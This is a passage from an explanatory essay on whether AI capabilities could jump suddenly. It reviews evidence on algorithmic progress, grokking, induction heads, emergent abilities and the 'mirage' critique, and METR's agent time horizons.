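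That lack of success also makes the timing uncertain. A reader commenting on *Foom and Doom 1* argues that if language models stall, nothing suggests that a much better method will follow within five or ten years. Neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if the brain has one.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the wait may not be long. It applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted $a$ years has a $t/(a+t)$ chance of ending within the next $t$ years. Nine years after the transformer, the design behind today's language models, this gives a 25 per cent chance of an equally important idea within three years. But the essay doesn't predict a jump. In the past, new methods have allowed progress to continue when old ones reached their limits, so it predicts that the next one will start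 where language models stop and improve at about the same rate.

### One idea or many tools

Robin Hanson doubts that intelligence has a single core. He thinks ability comes from many separate tools and pieces of knowledge. Suppose a system uses a hundred tools, each of which multiplies its performance by 1.05. Together they multiply it by about 131, but the last tool added improves it by only 5 per cent. If instead nothing works without one particular idea, the whole gain comes when that idea is added.

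AI Impacts doesn't think a jump is likely even if intelligence is simple. People have invented many simple things, but large discontinuities are rare, so simple inventions can't usually cause them. AI Impacts would find the argument from simplicity compelling if intelligence turned out to be unusually simple for an invention and simple inventions turned out to cause jumps its researchers had missed.

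Byrnes concedes that people rarely take years longer than necessary to find the breakthrough behind a very profitable technology. His counterexamples are wheeled suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. They show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, but a wheeled suitcase is only somewhat better than one without wheels. Of the four, only the chain reaction suddenly gave people far more of something they had long wanted. Byrnes also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved math problem with a million-dollar prize, because its proof could be short yet take a very long time to find.

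### Where language models' efficiency came from

AI's history provides a better test, because researchers can rerun old methods and measure how much each change helped. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find which changes were responsible.

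They measured each change by its compute-equivalent gain. If an old method uses compute $C$ and a new one achieves the same result with $C/f(C)$, the gain is $f(C)$. A gain of 10 means the new method needs a tenth of the compute. For some changes $f(C)$ is about the same at every scale, while for others it grows as $C$ grows.

Before 2017, a leading design for language models was the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time and carries forward a compressed memory of what came before. The transformer can connect each word directly with any earlier one. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models of both kinds, with up to about 29 million parameters, and also removed later refinements from the transformer to see what each had contributed. Most of these refinements had each saved less than half the compute, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the transformer's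 own, gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured total was 7.9-fold.

The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues calculated a similar effect for a correction to the training recipe, which hardly matters for small models but matters a lot for large ones. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed with a model called Chinchilla that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion.

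Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to the compute developers used in 2023. Because the gains multiply, the table gives each gain's share of the total on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72 per cent |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16 per cent |
| Smaller changes with a fixed gain | 2.6 | 12 per cent |
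| All changes | about 3,360 | 100 per cent |

Two changes therefore account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed progress, which looks more like a few important ideas than Hanson's hundred tools. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar pattern from a literature review and tests on a 165-million-parameter model. Josephson estimates that the transformer gave a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale, while three smaller improvements together gave about 3.5 times.

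These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The curves begin at $10^{16}$ operations, and the 2023 estimate is for about a million times more, so a small error in the slope would greatly change the multipliers. Also, 3,360 is still short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. The smaller changes may matter more than these figures suggest. Gundlach and colleagues assign a fixed gain of 2 to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that put this gain at 7 and 20, and in both it grows with scale.

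The reconstruction also leaves out data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, notes in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name, because some of the improvement comes from better training data. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a recent small language model, matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 but costs $73 to train instead of about $43,000. Byrnes (2026) suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this 600-fold saving might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the hardware, and 8 from better data. Data is the largest factor, though he offers this breakdown only as a plausibility check.

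Byrnes thinks this history supports a sudden takeoff, though he calls the evidence weak. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and its training recipe, better learning algorithms have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018. If developers get close to the limit of a new method soon after finding it, they won't be slowed down by the need for a long series of further discoveries.

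A reply headed *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* disputes the estimate by listing many separate techniques from openly documented models, including one training method that reportedly doubles efficiency by itself. Even if Byrnes's estimate is right, language models needed years of growing compute and better data to benefit from the transformer. He expects a brain-like method to need little of either, so his case for a sudden takeoff depends more on that expectation than on the history of language models.

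### Why a late idea could bring a bigger jump

The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so it would have caused a larger jump if developers had found it later. Gundlach and colleagues put its advantage over the LSTM at about 77 times at 2017 levels of compute. At 2023 levels, with the corrected recipe, the advantage is about 1,300 times. The compute used for notable models grew about 4.1 times a year, so the first figure is worth about three years of that growth and the second about five. Even if nobody had found the transformer until 2023, the jump would have been below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

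The choice of baseline matters here too. Byrnes estimates that algorithms alone have brought improvements of 30 per cent a year since 2018, and at that rate the 77-fold gain equals about 17 years of progress. That would be a moderate discontinuity in training efficiency, but not in what the best systems could do, because growing compute was improving them much faster than 30 per cent a year.

The transformer's benefits arrived over several years, as developers built larger models. Gains from one old idea can therefore look like a series of new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers kept enlarging one kind of transformer without changing its design, its efficiency would appear to grow by 63 per cent a year relative to the LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer.

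A new idea might not need years of scaling up before it has a large effect. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* points out that developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and that they have now done this. They could train a new kind of model at full size as soon as they were willing to take the risk. If its advantage also grew with scale, most of the gain could come from the first few large training runs. The essay's forecast that progress will continue at the same rate seems too confident for an idea of this kind.

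But more compute also makes such ideas easier to find. Forethought argues that even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM today, because it might still be 100 times better, instead of 1,000. The industry would probably not miss an advantage that large for long. Ideas that look poor in small tests are more likely to be missed. Josephson cites multi-query attention, a way to save memory in transformers. Its inventors tested it mainly on small models in 2019, when memory was not a serious problem, and it became important only as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might make small models worse and large ones better. Researchers would never find these methods if they dropped whatever failed at small scale.

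### Reasoning training

In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Other models could already do this when asked. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the company added large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to use its reasoning productively. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour leads to success. o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions.

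Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early reasoning models gained as much on three science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from about ten times more compute in their original training. At a growth rate of 4.1 times a year, compute takes about 20 months to increase tenfold. Epoch AI says the improvement was as big as the one from the transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

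The principle is simple enough to count as one idea. *o1 a technical primer* describes it as the simplest way to add search to a language model, because the model learns to explore possible answers within its own text and needs no separate search program. But both of its ingredients, step-by-step reasoning and reinforcement learning, existed before o1. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* traces the first to a May 2022 paper that introduced the trick of telling a model to think step by step, so people had been getting part of the benefit for two years before o1 appeared. Reinforcement learning is much older, and AlphaZero had relied on it.

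The missing ingredient may have been a good enough starting model. Forethought notes that reasoning training needs some successes to reinforce, and that small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts have only a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a success. If it solves the problem once in a hundred attempts, a thousand should produce about ten successes. A problem can therefore become trainable quite quickly as models improve. But problems vary in difficulty, so they don't all become trainable at the same time. Forethought thinks the gains from reasoning training probably grow with scale, but says nobody has measured this properly.

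The idea also needed several supporting methods. One published version has four stages: training on worked examples, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, further training on the model's own best answers, and reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argues that reasoning training should count as an efficiency gain, because it allows a smaller model to match a larger one. Byrnes lists it separately because he can't easily express it as efficiency, so his estimate of less than tenfold progress excludes one of the largest recent improvements.

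o1 did not bring its whole gain at once either. OpenAI found that performance kept improving as it spent more compute on reinforcement learning and let the model think for longer, so developers could buy further gains gradually. OpenAI also couldn't keep the idea to itself. It published few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025, along with a description of how it had trained it. Copying doesn't make the first step any smaller, but here it reduced one company's lead to about four months.

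## Sudden changes inside neural networks during training

A new idea could make AI improve suddenly, but so could an abrupt change inside a network during training, even if its design stayed the same. If important abilities arrived this way, a jump would not require a discovery.

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. At each training step, the network makes predictions on some examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, called the loss. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss on that token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6, in units called nats. The average loss over many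 tokens usually falls smoothly. Since each step is small, an abrupt change here means one that happens within a short part of a training run.

### Grokking

The best-known example comes from modular arithmetic, in which counting starts again at a fixed number, as it does at twelve on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock, for instance, is two o'clock. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of all possible problems in division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Every number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs did not indicate that 5 comes after 4.

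The network got nearly all its training problems right within 1,000 steps, but only by memorising them. On the other half of the problems, which it had not trained on, it showed almost no sign of learning until about step 100,000. It then improved, becoming almost perfect near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues named this late improvement grokking. It looks sudden when steps are plotted on a logarithmic scale, but it took up most of the run.

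The delay depended on how much data the network had. In one task, when the training set contained 25 to 30 per cent of the problems, removing 1 per cent lengthened the typical delay by 40 to 50 per cent. With much larger training sets, accuracy on the training problems and on new ones rose roughly together. For one of the more complicated formulas, the network memorised the training problems but never learned to solve new ones.

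Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the wait. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, and then took the finished network apart. It had learned to treat numbers as angles. Adding two angles adds the numbers, and going past a full turn takes care of starting again at zero. To add $a$ and $b$, the network gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

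$$\sum_{k} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

where $k$ takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every cosine equals 1 for the right answer. A single value of $k$ would not separate the answers well: with $k=14$ alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. With all five counted equally, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong one only about 1.4.

Once they knew the finished method, Nanda and colleagues could look for traces of it in earlier versions of the network. They checked how well each version did with only these five frequencies, and how much worse it did on its training sums without them. They found three phases. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

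| Epochs | Inside the network | Accuracy on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorises its training sums | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The angle method forms and gradually takes over from memory | Low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade away | Rises quickly to nearly 100 per cent |

The general method was therefore in place before accuracy jumped. Weight decay, a standard part of training that keeps shrinking the parameters, drove the change. The angle method needs smaller parameters than a memorised list, so weight decay favours it. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or a similar restraint, though Power and colleagues' division network did.

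In this network, the sudden change was gradual underneath, and the result is often taken to mean that sudden changes in general are too. But the researchers could measure the hidden progress only after they had reverse-engineered the trained network, and they say they cannot predict when such a jump will come. Their measures may also not work for other networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes later findings that different training settings lead to different circuits for the same sums.

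The long delay also depends partly on how the experiment is set up. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic. More data also removes the delay, but the change can still be sudden. When Nanda and colleagues trained their networks on enough sums, the loss fell sharply on both the training sums and unseen sums at the same time.

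### A copying circuit in language models

Language models go through at least one abrupt change that affects many kinds of problems. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied 34 transformers for *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) and found that a simple copying circuit forms within a short period early in training.

Transformers contain attention heads, components that pick out which earlier tokens to draw information from. The induction circuit needs two heads in different layers. One attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The other, the induction head, finds an earlier place where the current token appeared and raises the probability of the token that came next there. For example, the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeats the name "Dursleys" several times, and once the circuit has formed, the model becomes much better at predicting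 "leys" after "Durs". But it becomes worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared twice.

Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model benefits from context by comparing its loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. The difference was under 0.15 nats until the model had trained on roughly 2.5 billion tokens. By roughly 5 billion tokens it had risen to about 0.4 nats, where it stayed. The model then typically gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, up from less than 1.2 times. This change took place within the first few per cent of a large model's training and left a visible bump in the average loss.

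Models with a single layer, which can't form the circuit, never showed this gain. When the researchers changed the design so that a single layer could form it, the gain appeared. In small models with only attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all the benefit of context. For large models, the researchers had only a correlation, sometimes from as few as 15 saved versions of a model. Some deeper change, such as learning to combine layers at all, could have caused both the circuit and the gain.

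Later work has strengthened the case. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found that loss also fell suddenly as the circuit formed in a controlled task. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) showed that, in a simplified transformer, the training time before an induction head forms grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

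Sudden changes also occur in ordinary language models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the Pythia models, whose developers saved many versions during training. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated series of numbers. The probability of the right answer stayed close to zero, then leapt between two saved versions 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. When the researchers made the attention heads in the earlier version attend to the same tokens as in the later one, most of the ability appeared immediately. This is causal evidence that the earlier version had mainly lacked the right attention patterns. The largest of these models had 410 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems have.

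Every model with more than one layer acquired induction heads at about the same point in training and improved by about the same amount, whatever its size. Induction heads therefore did not make one generation of models suddenly better than the last, and comparing only finished models would have shown no jump.

### Many small steps under a smooth curve

If networks learn some things abruptly, it may seem odd that the average loss is so smooth. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation. Suppose that what a network learns consists of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently used ones first. Suppose also that the $k$-th skill is useful with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, where $\alpha$ is a positive number. If each skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever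 it is needed, the loss that remains after $n$ skills is approximately

$$L_n - L_\infty \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss of a network with every skill. This is the same kind of smooth curve, a power law, that researchers find when they enlarge real language models. With $\alpha = 1$, the numbers look like this:

| Skills learned | Share of removable loss that remains | Share that the latest skill removed |
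|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 per cent | 61 per cent |
| 10 | 5.8 per cent | 0.61 per cent |
| 100 | 0.60 per cent | 0.0061 per cent |

A network may learn its hundredth skill as abruptly as its first, but the hundredth reduces the loss by only a ten-thousandth as much, so nobody would notice it in the average. If learning a skill takes a fixed number of relevant examples, the hundredth also needs ten thousand times as much data as the first.

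Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 artificial puzzles, some much more common than others. In each, the network had to tell whether three particular digits in a string of 100 ones and zeros contained an odd or even number of ones. Networks went from failing a puzzle to solving it within a narrow range of network size or amount of training data, generally learning the more common puzzles first, and the average loss followed a power law. This shows that the mechanism works on data built to suit it. The results were less clear in real language models, where the loss on some tokens fell at one particular model size but the loss on most tokens fell at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most tokens draws on several skills, but the same pattern would also appear if many skills improved gradually.

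Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, have since found more direct support for the first half of the model. They grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways during training and found frequent breakthroughs that the average loss had hidden. The order of learning is less settled. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) argues that a skill's waiting time is inversely proportional to its frequency only under one basic training procedure. Models may also need to learn some skills before others, since research reviewed in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) found that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

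If skills depend on each other, one skill learned late could make many others possible, and the steps might no longer average out. Percolation theory, which studies when scattered links join into one large network, can describe this. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) applied it to transformers trained on a formal language, an artificial language with exact rules. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes each point in the network as a regularity that the model has learned, and each link as a connection between two regularities that it can use together. In this account, an ability appears when enough regularities form one connected cluster.

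The simplest random network shows how steep this can be. If each point has 0.9 links on average, the largest cluster contains a negligible share of the points. At 1.1 links it contains 18 per cent, at 1.5 links 58 per cent, and at 2 links 80 per cent. The share changes continuously as links are added, but there is a real threshold below which it stays negligible. Similarly, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) argues that a model's sudden mastery of whole words can come from smooth changes to its parameters.

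Of these models, percolation comes closest to supporting a threshold for general intelligence, because one cluster could cover many subjects. But the evidence comes from small neural networks and artificial languages. A large language model might contain thousands of separate clusters that cross their thresholds at different times, in which case its overall ability would rise smoothly.

### The same training with different luck

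A training run's random seed is a number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers of each size, differing only in their seeds, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters. Some runs had learned a method that worked for longer numbers, while others had not.

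In a hypothetical example, successful training runs score 90 per cent, failed runs score 5 per cent, and larger models succeed more often.

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 per cent | 30.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 45 per cent | 43.3 | 5 |
| 3 | 60 per cent | 56.0 | 90 |
| 4 | 75 per cent | 68.8 | 90 |

The average score rises steadily with model size, but almost no model scores near the average. The most common score jumps from 5 to 90 between the second and third sizes, although nothing special happens there. Someone who trains one model of each size might see a jump at any point, or none, and could easily mistake luck for a threshold.

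Zhao and colleagues did find a true threshold, a minimum model size below which no run succeeded. Some runs succeeded once the models had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer, but most did not succeed until the models were considerably larger. The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring method had not created them.

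Training a large language model 80 times from scratch is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took finished models, randomised the last attention layer and the output layer, and retrained them on news articles mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the retrained versions of a model with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at least 25 per cent, which is the score expected from guessing among four options. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached about 25 per cent or more every time. The split was mainly between models that could answer in the required format and models that couldn't, which is a much smaller difference than whether they knew the answers.

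Baherwani and colleagues ran complete training runs with ten random seeds for each model size. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue the repeated series. All ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned it earlier on average. A company that trains its largest model only once can't tell from the result whether a missing skill is out of reach at that size or the run was unlucky.

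### The "aha moment" in R1-Zero

In 2025, many people thought they had seen an abrupt change in a much larger model, DeepSeek's R1-Zero. DeepSeek had trained this forerunner of its reasoning model R1 by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which had only learned to predict text. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek reported that the model's answers became longer and more accurate during training, and that it had an "aha moment" when it began to reconsider what it had written, often using the word "wait". If so, a large model had developed a general habit of reasoning without being taught it.

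Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 maths questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero. It already wrote "wait" and "aha" and went back over its work. R1-Zero did so more often, but its reflections did not necessarily go along with better answers.

Liu and colleagues also question what the growing length of the answers means. The training method spread the penalty for a wrong answer evenly over its tokens. If the penalty is 1, each token receives 0.01 in a 100-token answer but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discouraged long wrong answers less than short ones, which may be part of the reason the answers grew.

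Attempts to reproduce the aha moment gave mixed results. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) compares four projects that used models for images and text, two of which reported an aha moment. *SRPO* (2025) reports little self-checking early in training and then a gradual increase, which supports the view that reinforcement learning encourages reflection, but not that reflection appears in a single moment. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes another replication, in which the model learned to correct itself in complex ways without any human-sounding exclamations.

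A model's mathematical ability can also improve without the word "wait" becoming common. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models that almost never wrote the word. Accuracy on maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs. Some of that rise may overstate the gain in ability, since at least one base model scored badly partly because the prompt format did not suit it. In OLMo-3, whose training history is openly documented, the word became common during an intermediate stage of training whose data included written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised its frequency from about 5 to about 13 per thousand tokens.

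Kou and colleagues traced other models, so their results can't settle what happened in R1-Zero. But combined with Liu and colleagues' findings on its base model, they make it likely that R1-Zero had already learned from its training text to reconsider, and that reinforcement learning made it do so more often. R1-Zero's accuracy did improve, but there is little reason to think the improvement came from a sudden insight.

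### From one skill to general ability

The experiments on small models leave little doubt that networks can learn single skills abruptly. A particular skill, including a dangerous one, may therefore appear suddenly and without warning even when the average loss falls smoothly.

General ability, by contrast, depends on many skills. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of learning each of 1,000 skills. If the outcomes are independent, it will usually learn between about 470 and 530 of them, so the total is quite predictable even though no individual skill is. The total would jump only if the model learned many skills at once, which would require those skills to depend on something they share.

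Induction heads come close to being such a shared ingredient. They improve predictions wherever text repeats itself, and the two parts of the circuit do much less separately than together. They show that a network can gain something broadly useful in a short time, as supporters of a single new operation such as Merge believe early humans did. But such a gain may add little to a network's overall ability, since a two-layer model with induction heads is still very weak.

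A broad change of this kind could surprise developers if it happened between one model and the next. Induction heads formed over about one doubling of training data. If developers enlarged their training runs gradually, at the recent rate of about 4.1 times a year, a doubling would take around six months, and they would see weaker versions of the change along the way. But developers train separate models, and if each uses ten times as much compute as the last, the whole change can fall between two of them. They would then see it all at once, unless they had tested the new model while it was still training.

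A change this broad should show up in the average loss. Olsson and colleagues found only one bump in the training runs they examined, and it came from the induction heads early in training.

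## When smooth progress looks or acts like a jump

An AI's test scores can jump even if nothing inside it changes abruptly. A scoring rule that gives credit only for right answers can hide small improvements until they add up to a right answer. An AI's practical usefulness can jump too, because a system that is nearly good enough for a job may be far less useful than one that is just good enough.

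### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph of scores against model size, performance stays close to chance up to some size and then rises well above chance. Someone who had tested only the smaller models would have had no reason to expect the rise.

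Arithmetic is one example. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute. Scores then rose sharply at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, in the 13-billion-parameter model. Google's LaMDA models improved just as sharply, but only at 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about $10^{22}$ operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did much better.

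GPT-3 also failed a test of word meanings called Word in Context, even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that its design or training method might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than chance without the design changes they had proposed. Its score jumped between the 62-billion-parameter version and the 540-billion-parameter version, but those sizes are too far apart to tell how steep the rise was in between. Wei and colleagues also warn that the size at which an ability appears isn't fixed, since better training data can make it appear in a smaller model.

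### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model must get ten steps right to complete a task, and it gets each one right independently with probability $p$. It then completes the task with probability $p^{10}$.

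| Chance of getting a step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1 per cent |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11 per cent |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35 per cent |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60 per cent |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90 per cent |

Between the second row and the fourth, the number of correct steps rises by less than a fifth, but the success rate on the whole task rises more than fivefold. A small test makes the contrast look sharper. A model that succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time has a 91 per cent chance of scoring zero on a hundred such tasks, so it would seem to lack the ability.

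This relation is non-linear, but it has no threshold. If developers halve the error rate per step every year, starting from 40 per cent, success on the ten-step task rises from 0.6 per cent to 11, 35, 60 and 78 per cent over four years. Success on a hundred-step task rises in a very similar way starting three years later, from 0.6 per cent to 8, 28, 53 and 73 per cent. Longer tasks therefore become possible later, but no more suddenly.

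Schaeffer and his co-authors tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only a completely correct answer counted, scores on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got more answers completely right than chance would predict.

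They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that had supplied many of the claimed cases. More than 92 per cent of its emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the right option a higher probability than any other. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, the jumps disappeared.

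Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps deliberately. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to gain the ability to rebuild images suddenly.

### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Wei and colleagues had already anticipated part of this critique. They had warned that exact matching could hide gradual gains, and had found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss improved in small models whose scores hadn't moved. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because abilities also emerged on tasks where the model only had to choose an answer, not produce a long sequence correctly.

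All-or-nothing scoring can create a jump on a single multiple-choice question. A model fails if it gives the right option a probability of 24 per cent and divides the rest equally among three wrong ones, but passes if it gives the right option 26 per cent. An exam contains many questions, though, and if models began to get them right at different sizes, the average score would rise gradually. The average jumps only if models begin to get many questions right at about the same size, and the scoring rule alone doesn't explain why they would.

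*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives evidence that they sometimes do. It tracks models' performance on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, over the course of training. Performance stayed flat until the training loss fell below a certain level and then improved, whether the measure was accuracy, the probability of the right answer or the Brier score. This is good evidence that scoring isn't the whole explanation, though it doesn't show what the models had learned. They may have learned the required answer format, which was the main difference among the models that Zhao, Qin and colleagues retrained. A model that learns the format could improve on every question at once without learning any history or law.

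Some thresholds come from a network's design. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. Layers come in whole numbers, so changing how the task is scored can't remove this threshold. The paper presents this as a very strong counterargument to the mirage claim, but Schaeffer and colleagues had explicitly said that language models might have real emergent abilities, and claimed only that some of the published ones were products of the analysis. The retrieval task shows that a real threshold is possible, but it doesn't show that one explains GPT-3's arithmetic.

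A different objection is that people often need the whole answer. A bank transfer with nine of the ten digits in the account number right still goes to the wrong account. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly under a pass-or-fail measure but gradually under a finer one. The finer measure is better for understanding how networks learn or forecasting what the next one will do, but passing or failing may be all that matters to someone who has to rely on the result or defend against it. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best measure depends on what people want, and that they know of no study of whether human judgement has its own thresholds.

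### Long tasks and the rate of failure

The same arithmetic applies when an AI agent works through a long task. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half its attempts. Agents usually finish much faster than people do, so the horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can keep working.

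Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model of METR's results. An agent has the same chance $r$ of failing in each minute of human working time, so it completes a task of $t$ minutes with probability

$$S(t) = (1-r)^t$$

This is the formula for radioactive decay, and the 50 per cent horizon is the agent's half-life. The reasoning is that a long task consists of many smaller ones, and failing any of them means failing the whole task. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25 per cent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

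| Failure rate per minute | 50 per cent horizon | 80 per cent horizon | 99 per cent horizon | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 69 minutes | 22 minutes | 1 minute | 0.8 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 693 minutes | 223 minutes | 10 minutes | 62 per cent |

Making the agent ten times more reliable makes every horizon ten times longer, with no threshold. But someone who has only eight-hour tasks would see it go from almost useless to succeeding more than half the time. Someone who needed 99 per cent reliability on those tasks would still find it useless. Assuming that horizons double every seven months, Ord calculated that the 99 per cent horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50 per cent horizon did.

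Under the model, the 80 per cent horizon is also about a third of the 50 per cent one, whatever the failure rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports METR's original results, in which the 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent ones. The gap was wider still in METR's first figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its 50 per cent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, which should have put the 80 per cent horizon at about 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. The agent failed on short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would imply, given how well it did on long ones.

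Part of this gap may be noise. METR (2026) gives the longer horizon a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR also fits a single two-parameter curve to all the results, so the two horizons aren't independent. If an agent improves only on very hard tasks, the curve becomes flatter and the agent's 80 per cent horizon can get shorter, even though it hasn't become worse at any task.

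Even so, the pattern across many models was enough to change Ord's mind. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate after a new analysis of METR's data. The analysis used a more flexible curve:

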